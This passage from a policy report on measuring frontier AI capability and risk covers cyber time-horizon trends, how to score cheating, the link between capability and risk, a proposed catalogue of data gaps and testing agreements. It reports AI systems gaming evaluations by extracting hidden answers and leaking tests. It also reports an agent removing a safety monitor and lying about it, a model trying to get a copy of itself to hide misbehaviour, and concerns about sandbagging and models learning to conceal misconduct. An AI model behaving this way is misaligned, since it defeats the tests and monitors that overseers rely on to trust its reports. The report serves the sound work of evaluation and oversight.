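Every step adds uncertainty because experts work at different speeds, tasks in the suite may be unusually easy for AI, and a few models may determine the slope of the trend line. Evaluators can test for some of these problems by resampling the tasks many times or by refitting the line without one model. Neither check can detect whether the whole suite differs from real attacks.

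### From eight months to 4.7, and past both

AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. The Trends Report called this an upper bound, meaning the true doubling time could be shorter, but the press release said only "roughly doubling every eight months". By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, according to its May publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

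Some of that change may come from the trend line's later starting date. The chart in the Trends Report went back to early 2023, whereas the newer estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The new estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. That agreement is somewhat weaker support than it looks, because the two series use the same method and cover many of the same developers' models.

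Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either doubling time implied. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes 80% of the time. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is about five and a half doublings longer. Reaching that length should have taken about 44 months at the slower rate and 26 months at the faster one. Within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six.

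That does not quite measure a 12-hour horizon. The suite had only six long tasks, few of them with human completion times, so AISI could not tell how far beyond it the two models could go. It also did not conclude whether they had started a faster trend. But the growth of 1.3- to 1.6-fold per quarter, used above to choose a reporting interval, now looks more like a cautious estimate than the full range of plausible growth.

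AISI had capped the models at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them with older ones. On its cyber ranges it allowed up to 100 million, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. Without the cap on the shorter tasks, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It later found that the choice of cap affects both how capable each model looks and how fast the frontier appears to move. A standing assessment should therefore measure the trend with one fixed cap and publish a second result with a cap closer to what a determined attacker would use.

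Harder tests alone don't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and its two successors never failed, so AISI could tell there had been a large jump but could not estimate a growth rate from it. Assessors need tasks at many levels of difficulty, including some that no current model can do, and they need to replace the tasks before the best models can complete them all. Zero Energy took five months to build and secure, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted AISI as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it".

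### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

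METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it published what would happen under other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest score for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, which equals roughly 19 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the lowest score puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest score implies that it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

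There is a reasonable case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure seems fair because the model has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success measures skill at finding loopholes, which matters for security but is a different skill. Discarding the attempts sounds neutral, but in this case it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to evaluators, which explains the very wide interval.

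METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This judgement is sensible but relies partly on the developer's numbers. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review its post and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, although METR changed no conclusion as a result.

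A government report should probably keep METR's strict rule for its main series so that new models can be compared with earlier ones. It should print the other figures and the rate of cheating alongside that series. If the figures differ by more than a year of normal progress, as they did here, officials shouldn't put any of them in a headline.

Journalists can cause similar confusion by reporting a single run. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The shorter time is useful for judging how fast an attack could be, but the median is better for comparison with the next model.

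### What a synthesis can add

AISI mostly reports its own tests. The International AI Safety Report instead brings together evidence from others, so it can cover questions that tests can't answer, such as how many people use AI and what may happen to jobs. The report began with the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it, and AISI houses its secretariat.

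Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, and governments take part through an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. According to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025), the panel gave "technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses a particular policy. This arrangement gives governments a reason to read the report without letting them negotiate its findings.

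The November 2025 update covers technical safeguards and risk management. Such updates, much like the short notices in the model mandate, let the contributors revisit one fast-moving subject without rewriting the whole report, but they still have to wait for somebody to publish the underlying research. The second full edition, published in February 2026, reported that AI could complete some software tasks that take a programmer several hours. Within three months, AISI's suite of cyber tasks up to 12 hours long was too easy for the best models.

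A synthesis is better suited to recording disagreement. AISI said that its Trends Report was not a forecast. The second International AI Safety Report, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins noted, does set out scenarios for progress up to 2030, with research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Progress might stop near current levels, slow down, continue steadily or speed up dramatically. On employment, the report records that some experts expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect widespread AI use to reduce both jobs and wages. Officials who have to plan for either outcome learn more from seeing both views than from an average of them.

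The report also describes weaknesses in the evidence. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes its warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. For most of the risks the report covers, there is little systematic data on how often harm occurs or how serious it is. The contributors also don't know whether today's safeguards will work on more capable systems. Better tests can narrow the evaluation gap, but assessors need records from companies, police and victims to find out how often criminals already misuse a model.

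### Why capability is not risk

Risk depends not only on what a model can do but also on whether anyone will use it to cause harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow. For deliberate misuse, a rough version is

expected harm = attempts × share with working access × chance of success × damage per success

A capability test helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but only against the defences in the test. Suppose one model breaks into a network every time, but only one in a hundred would-be attackers can get past its safeguards. Another succeeds one time in ten, and anyone can download it without safeguards. With the same number of would-be attackers and the same damage per successful attack, the weaker model causes ten times as much harm. Real cases are messier, partly because a more capable model may also attract more attackers, but the example shows why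 ranking models by capability can mislead readers about risk.

Zero Energy is a good test of how to handle this. The models had to obtain an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) in the simulated company's research network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. AISI ran automated protection on the machines, but no human team watched for intruders. One important Windows protection was also off because it did not work well in the test environment. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login details.

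These conditions all made the task easier than a real attack. Others may have made it harder, since the network had no real users and none of the neglected old systems that real companies accumulate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that the network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for what the models could do with a larger budget or human help, but too strong for how they would do against the network AISI had meant to build.

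To turn such a result into a judgement about risk, officials need four further kinds of evidence.

An attack requires a threat actor who wants to carry it out and can organise it. Intelligence and police agencies know more about these actors than AI testers do. The NCSC publishes a separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which projects AI-enabled threats to 2028. The Jakarta Post reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. These show that people are attempting such attacks, but not that frontier models were decisive.

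*Safeguards and access.* Attackers who use a company's service have to get past the model's refusals, evade monitoring and avoid having their accounts closed. They can bypass these safeguards once a comparable model is available as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It expects open-weight models to reach abilities like those of the Astra models, possibly in 2027. The risk could therefore rise sharply that year even if the best closed models did not improve.

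Exposure depends on how many targets are vulnerable and what they control. Most organisations use cloud services that Zero Energy did not include, so AISI's result doesn't directly apply to them.

A security team might stop an attack that would succeed against an unattended network. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that an attacker would have to gain initial access and then "avoid or outpace any detection or security team". AISI has not yet shown how often the models could do that.

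The NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, take systems offline if they don't need internet access, and revisit old risk assessments. AISI explained what the models did, and on the same day the NCSC, which knows about threats and defences, explained what the results meant for everyone else. This is a good arrangement for a standing assessment to copy, because testers who had to produce the whole judgement alone would be guessing about criminals and company networks.

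Assessing loss of control requires different evidence, because there may be no human attacker. Assessors have to know whether a model tends to act against instructions, whether anyone would notice if it did, and what its developer lets it do. Much of the risk arises before release, so tests of finished models can miss it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging during development.

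The trend in observed bad behaviour is also hard to interpret. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found no model reasoning openly about doing so. But its detection methods became less accurate on harder tasks. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse behaviour. It wrote that it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

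So if a future edition reported that cheating had halved, readers would not know whether that was good news. METR argued that assessors would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out. OpenAI voluntarily told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A developer that kept such incidents to itself could have looked safer than OpenAI even if its models behaved worse.

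## Building the catalogue of data gaps

The last clause of the model mandate requires each edition to list the data that assessors sought but did not get, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for good news. METR already does some of this. In its November work on Anthropic, it had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's summary in German, which mentions a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR had earlier found a gap in Anthropic's February risk report that a reader looking only for blacked-out passages would have missed. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied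 heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust one report, but they don't make anyone responsible for getting the missing evidence. A gap catalogue does so by publishing, for each data gap, who holds the data, the remedy, the responsible body and a deadline. The next edition can then record which gaps have closed. Developers could use the catalogue too. OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards, and gave its costly pause in September as an example.

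### The G20's list after the financial crisis

Financial officials built a similar catalogue after the 2008 crisis. Supervisors had struggled to trace how losses at one institution would spread to others, partly because nobody collected enough data across borders or in markets such as repo, where firms borrow short-term against securities. In April 2009, G20 finance ministers and central bankers asked the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to identify the missing data. That autumn, staff at the two bodies produced 20 numbered recommendations, which began the G20 Data Gaps Initiative.

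One recommendation required the staff to present a plan and timetable for the others by June 2010 and to report progress every year after that. Another called for a common template for data on the largest international financial institutions. AI assessors face much the same problem, because a few private companies hold most of the evidence and each records it in its own way.

A second phase began in 2015, again with 20 recommendations, and put more weight on collecting comparable data regularly. A third phase followed in 2022 with 14 recommendations and added subjects such as climate change and digital finance. Both phases called for better data sharing, so officials still hadn't solved that problem 13 years after they started. It is probably easier for experts to agree on a template than to persuade data holders to share the data for it.

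AI assessors should copy the numbering and the yearly progress reports, but they need to move faster. The second phase ran for about six years, and a capability that doubles every eight months would double nine times in that period. AI assessors also start with less power, since central banks and statistical offices could already require a good deal of data from firms in their own countries.

### What each entry should contain

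Each entry has eight fields. The first is the policy question, so that officials don't collect a figure merely because a company can supply it. The second is the quantity, with a unit and a period, and the third is the organisation that holds it. The fourth is the best current source and its flaws. The remaining fields are the access assessors would need, the cost to them and to the developer, the body responsible for getting the data, and the deadline.

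The assessors should take most care in identifying what is wrong with the present source, because the remedy depends on it. If nobody publishes a figure, the assessors have to ask for it. If developers define a figure differently, publishing more won't help until they agree on a definition. If only the developer can check a figure, the assessors need to see the records behind it. A legislator who responded to all three problems with a general duty of transparency might get many more figures that nobody could compare or verify.

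Each deadline also needs a test for whether the gap has been closed. Otherwise the responsible body could declare it closed just because a company had sent something. For a comparability gap, a reasonable test is that at least two developers have supplied figures using the same definition and the assessors have checked a sample of the underlying records. Assessors should also be free to drop an entry if closing the gap would take more resources than the answer is worth, provided they publish the reason.

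### What developers publish now

Charnock and colleagues drew up the most detailed set of questions about **internal deployment**, with 15 questions on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers have already answered a few in passing. As Charnock and colleagues note, OpenAI has said its researchers used its Codex coding system to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, and that the company set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before wide internal use. An assessment needs a regular account of every important internal model, including those that never lead to a release.

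It also needs a definition that developers can't easily game. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as research on future models, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper's narrower definition excludes models that outsiders can use, so a developer could lower its reported internal use by releasing the model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how AI is changing the company's own research, gives some data on **training and inference compute** (inference means running a finished model). In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyber risks. Over the following week, in the training workloads it analysed, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. An official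 who saw only the Astra figure would have concluded that OpenAI had cut back sharply, when it had mostly shifted processors to other models. Assessors therefore need each company's total compute, split between training, research experiments, internal use of models and service to customers.

*Results on unreleased models* can change a conclusion within weeks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration in its models' progress at 1.7 times. METR's comparable estimate was 1.9 times, and Infobae reported that it was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also published benchmark results for Mythos Preview before releasing it. But developers choose when to disclose such results, so assessors can't compare several companies' best internal models as of the same date.

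Companies describe *safeguard failures* and *near-misses* one at a time. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Such accounts can explain how a failure happened, but they can't show whether failures are becoming more common. That requires a rate:

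incident rate = incidents found / agent-days of use

If a company reports 10 incidents in 100,000 agent-days and then 20 in a million, its incident rate has fallen by four-fifths even though the count has doubled. The company may also find more incidents because it has improved its monitoring, so it should report what share of agent activity it monitors. The catalogue should keep near-misses separate from safeguard failures. A jailbreak that a tester finds is a safeguard failure, while an agent that nearly damages a live system is a near-miss, even without a human attacker.

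Developers usually describe their protection against **theft of model weights** in general terms, and for good reason, but assessors need to know how many intruders reached systems that hold weights and how outside security testers fared against those systems. A report of no thefts means little unless the company also states what it would have detected. Intelligence agencies may have some of the missing information, since they sometimes learn of a theft from the thief's side.

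Usage logs contain evidence of **misuse**, which any estimate of expected harm needs for its "attempts" term. The case studies developers publish of banned accounts can be useful warnings, but they are selected examples. Assessors need totals by type of misuse, the number of active accounts, and an estimate of how many cases the company's detection misses, but they rarely need to read anyone's conversations.

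A first draft of the catalogue could look like this.

| Gap | Policy question | Quantity to collect | Holder and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal deployment | How much do companies rely on models that outsiders can't examine? | Models in use, their tasks, and hours of work without human steering | Developers; quarterly return |
| 2. AI R&D automation | Is AI taking over its own development? | Share of research work that AI completes unaided | Developers; sample of work records |
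| 3. Compute | Are companies moving resources towards training or internal research? | Total compute, split by purpose | Developers and cloud providers; quarterly return |
| 4. Unreleased models | How far are internal models ahead of public ones? | Scores on fixed tests, on a fixed date | Developers; assessors run the tests |
| 5. Safeguard failures | Do safeguards withstand skilled attackers? | Expert hours to first success, and days to repair | Developers and outside testers; test records |
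| 6. Near-misses | How often do AI agents come close to serious harm? | Events by severity per 1,000 agent-days | Developers; incident records |
| 7. Theft of weights | Could a hostile state or criminal group obtain a frontier model? | Intrusions that reached the weights, and security test results | Developers, cloud providers, intelligence agencies; confidential return |
| 8. Misuse in usage logs | How many people attempt serious harm, and how? | Accounts closed per million active, by type of misuse | Developers; totals only |

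### What outside groups want disclosed

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers begin with four of their 15 questions: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards apply to internal models, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The researchers chose these four because the answers would be valuable and providing them would place little burden on companies.

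That is sensible for a voluntary start, but three of the four questions are likely to be answered in prose, which makes trends hard to track. A standing assessment should add at least one more number from the longer list, the share of inference compute that goes to internal models. Charnock and colleagues worry that a visible shift towards internal use could prompt rivals to race. Developers can reduce that risk by sending the detailed figure to government in confidence and publishing a summary.

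They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. They expect the main cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process, but they don't estimate it. They also acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if no outsider can check its reports. They think the company has only a weak incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against it later. That seems optimistic for a figure that no outsider could ever reconstruct.

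Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want information in five categories:

- the science of general AI progress
- AI's ability to automate particular research tasks
- each company's progress towards automating its research
- how companies manage the risks of that automation, including incidents
- the documents that describe how a company trains its models to behave

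Fist and colleagues mostly favour public disclosure, but they would require it by law only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. Companies would share the rest voluntarily. They argue that most leading American and Chinese developers already understand the industry-wide technical metrics, so publishing them would barely change who is ahead. They also point out that OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020.

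The plan's weakness is that the catalogue's second entry would depend on companies' goodwill, and goodwill didn't stop Anthropic from cutting much of the best evidence from METR's report. OpenAI, oddly, wants a stricter rule than the think tank does. It says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Requiring companies to report to the assessors in confidence would be a middle option that protects the details Fist and colleagues consider sensitive without letting each company decide what officials see.

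Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, puts more weight on compulsion. In a September letter to Senate leaders, it and other organisations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do or whether companies kept their own safety commitments (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. In October the group went further, proposing that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

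An audit can establish whether a company's figure is true, but comparing it with another company's figure also requires a common definition. For AI R&D automation, the definition is currently the harder problem.

### A worked entry: AI R&D automation

The policy question is whether AI systems are taking over their own development, and how soon that might make progress too fast for safeguards or laws to keep up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that public benchmarks can't answer this and that the evidence has to come from inside developers.

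Both Anthropic and OpenAI published such evidence in September 2026.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents against human working time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents | Over $600 at the prices customers pay |
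| OpenAI | Human help in successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | Over half needed at least one intervention |

Converting the second row into a percentage and comparing it with Anthropic's 26% could be misleading. If agents work 3.1 days for every human day, they account for 3.1/4.1, or about 76%, of all the hours. The comparison would then suggest that OpenAI had automated about three times as much of its research as Anthropic.

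That conclusion would be wrong because the two figures count different things. A researcher might spend a day planning an experiment and reviewing code while three agents attempt the same programming task, then keep the best attempt and rewrite part of it. That is three agent-workdays for one human workday on OpenAI's measure, but Claude might have led none of the work on Anthropic's. OpenAI's measure also includes the hours agents spend on failed attempts. It could fall as the technology improves, because a faster agent would do the same work in fewer hours.

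OpenAI's intervention rate seems closer to Anthropic's idea of leading the work, but it covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of a set of tasks and needed help with half of those, they would have completed 30% of the set unaided. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including some managers and people who build infrastructure. Adding or averaging the two companies' figures would produce a meaningless number.

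Anthropic's index has another weakness, which is that the company used its own models to rate the work. Even a fairly accurate rater can distort a small share. Let *s* be the true share of work that AI leads, *q* the chance that the rater recognises such work, and *r* the chance that it correctly classifies everything else. The observed share *o* is then

*o* = *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

which gives

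*s* = (*o* + *r* − 1) / (*q* + *r* − 1)

If the rater is right 90% of the time on both kinds of work, an observed 26% corresponds to a true share of 20%. If the rater is right only 80% of the time, the true share is about 9%. Anthropic's rater may be much better than this. But the error can change when the company changes its model, and readers could mistake that for a change in the research.

The index also doesn't measure acceleration. Suppose Claude took over 26% of the hours that researchers used to spend and did that work instantly. If everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. METR estimated 1.9 times for Anthropic and attributed most of the increase to AI. Both figures can be right because METR found that researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, which speeds up work that people still lead.

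Staff surveys don't fill the gap either. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering the informal polls, and because individual productivity is different from the company's rate of progress. METR had also criticised the sample size, wording and coarse answer options of an earlier survey in its review of the February risk report.

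A common definition could read:

*The AI R&D automation share is the proportion of AI research and development work, weighted by the time a skilled researcher would need for it without AI, that AI systems complete to an accepted standard in a calendar quarter without a person correcting or redirecting them.*

Weighting tasks by human time stops a company from raising its share with thousands of trivial ones. It also avoids a flaw in counting tokens, which can understate planning. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, but a decision that takes a researcher all afternoon may fill only a paragraph.

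Assessors would report the share separately for each phase of research. OpenAI already sorts agent use with Epoch's classification, which divides the work into deciding what to do, designing it, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. The overall figure would be

*A* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

where *a*ₖ is the automation share in phase *k* and *w*ₖ is that phase's share of researchers' time in a fixed base year. The weights have to stay fixed. Suppose AI completes 80% of coding and nothing else, and coding is half of all work, so *A* is 40%. If cheap coding leads the company to do twice as much of it, coding becomes two-thirds of all work. With changing weights, *A* would rise to 53% although AI had not learned to do anything new.

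Assessors would draw tasks at random from the company's records, including failures, and two outside raters would judge each one. With 300 tasks and a share near 26%, the margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way. Unequal weights would widen it, so small quarterly changes would mean little. The company's models could rate a much larger sample to narrow the margin, provided assessors used the human ratings to correct the models' errors.

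| Field | Entry 2 |
|---|---|
| Policy question | Is AI taking over its own development fast enough that safeguards or laws may lag behind? |
| Quantity | AI R&D automation share, overall and by phase, each quarter |
| Holder | Frontier developers, in their code repositories, experiment records and agent logs |
| Present source and defect | Anthropic's index and OpenAI's measures use different definitions, and neither company's figures have an independent check |
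| Access needed | A random sample of about 300 tasks per developer, which assessors read on company premises |
| Cost | About 300 assessor hours per developer per quarter, at half an hour per rater per task, plus the developer's set-up costs |
| Responsible body | CAISI, which agrees the definition with UK AISI |
| Deadline | Definition by 31 March 2027; pilot with two developers by 30 September; comparable figures by 31 January 2028 |

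For five developers, the assessors would need about 1,500 hours a quarter, or the work of three or four people. These figures are estimates, and the pilot should test them. It should also test whether raters agree on how long a task would take without AI, because that becomes harder to judge as fewer researchers work that way. If two raters regularly disagree by a factor of three, the assessors should simplify the definition before extending it to other companies.

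Even a good estimate of the automation share should appear beside a separate estimate of how fast capabilities are improving. A company might automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to finish. Another might make rapid progress with little automation because it found a better training method.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed data relevant to the catalogue's fourth entry. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a history of how well the company's models predict text, including results for an unreleased model. He proposed the measure as a common yardstick for safety limits.

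A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Evaluators can test it on *N* tokens of text that the developer kept out of training, and calculate

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *L* is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's figures, which use text from its internal codebase, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics that the company had set it. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability for the correct token (a geometric average) rose from about 37% to 47%.

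Pachocki expects further major capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. The measure is useful to an assessor because it can still be used when benchmarks become too easy. Officials can also track it before a company has finished turning a trained model into a product.

But perplexity would have missed much of the recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, despite being almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI improved its models mainly through post-training and step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The philosopher Toby Ord is also concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company took its measurements.

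Comparing companies is harder still because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 240 nats. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.80. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead removes this difference. In bits per byte, the usual unit, both models score 240/(1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.35.

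Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, its test data. This is a small example of how developers can close a comparability gap. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that other labs might need to use bits per byte and different datasets. Anthropic had not published a score at the time, and Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may have made doing so risky so soon after the company went public.

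The figures don't close the gap in entry 2. OpenAI's perplexity improved steeply in 2026, but the company attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. METR, by contrast, attributed about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. Without the common definition, outsiders can't tell whether the companies differ or whether the difference comes from comparing prediction scores with benchmark results.

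### Whether the list helps adversaries

A public catalogue could show hostile governments, criminals or careless companies where oversight is weak. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of safeguards could also help a misaligned model evade those safeguards. An official worried about these risks might want to keep the whole catalogue secret.

Keeping most entries secret would protect very little. Developers already know which figures they withhold, so the list gives them no new opportunity. A spy who reads that assessors lack comparable data on stolen weights still doesn't know which company is vulnerable or how to get in. But legislators, who can require the data, may not know it is missing. Charnock and colleagues make a useful distinction between general practices for shaping a model's behaviour, which a developer can usually discuss, and specific monitors and classifiers, whose details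 could expose a weakness.

Some entries need more protection. If a developer monitored only 40% of its agents' activity, publishing that figure could encourage an insider to work in the unmonitored 60%. Disclosing that a cloud provider keeps access logs for only 30 days would help a patient intruder. The public version of such an entry should give the policy question, the responsible body and the deadline. The company's name and the exact defect should go in a confidential annex.

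Officials could abuse this exception to hide embarrassing gaps. The catalogue should therefore number secret entries along with public ones, so that readers can see how many are secret. Each secret entry should become public after a year unless the assessors renew the restriction and tell the relevant committees why.

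## Getting access by agreement

Assessors can get much of the data in the gap catalogue by asking developers for it. A developer that agrees can open its systems within weeks, with no new law, but it decides what to open, to whom and for how long. Most of the government tests described so far depended on such agreements.

### What a developer can share

Assessors may ask for six main kinds of access, and each helps with different questions.

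| Access | Questions it helps to answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What can the public version do, and can outsiders break its safeguards? | Refusals hide some abilities |
| Version without safeguards | What could someone do who got past the safeguards or stole the model? | No evidence on how hard that would be |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail a task or hold back? Did it suspect a test? | A model may not write down what drives its behaviour |
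| Internal documents | What does the company know that it hasn't published? | The company wrote them |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written procedures? | Depends on who is allowed to talk |
| Usage data | How often do customers attempt misuse, and what do internal agents do all day? | Privacy, and misuse that nobody detected |

Evaluators with interface access send prompts to a model much as a customer would. They may also get checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that outside evaluators had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final release candidates. Evaluators need both because a company can change a model after they have tested it.

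If a model refuses most questions about pathogens, its score mainly measures how often it refuses. A version without safeguards lets evaluators estimate an attacker's chance of success, and the public version lets them estimate how many attackers would get past the safeguards. The earlier formula for expected harm requires both estimates.

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces as it works through a problem before answering. Developers often withhold raw traces from customers. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR received raw traces from each participating company's most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

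Documents can change a conclusion even when the assessors and the company mostly agree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

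Some faults appear only in the live system, so testing a finished model would not reveal them. During its work at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting caused the company's software to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

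Customer usage data is the hardest to get. Anthropic withholds it even from the METR staff who now work inside the company. So the catalogue's entry on misuse in usage logs remains unresolved even at Anthropic, the developer that has given outsiders the most access.

### Testing agreements in Washington and London

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in 2024, with the centre that is now CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five developers. By then, the two older agreements had been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

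Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before release, test them again afterwards and do joint research with the companies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that the companies had not yet released. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

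Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described them as every major American frontier lab. CAISI did not say how many of the 40 evaluations covered unreleased models, or whether any led a company to delay or change a release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Congress can learn little from the number of evaluations except that the centre is active.

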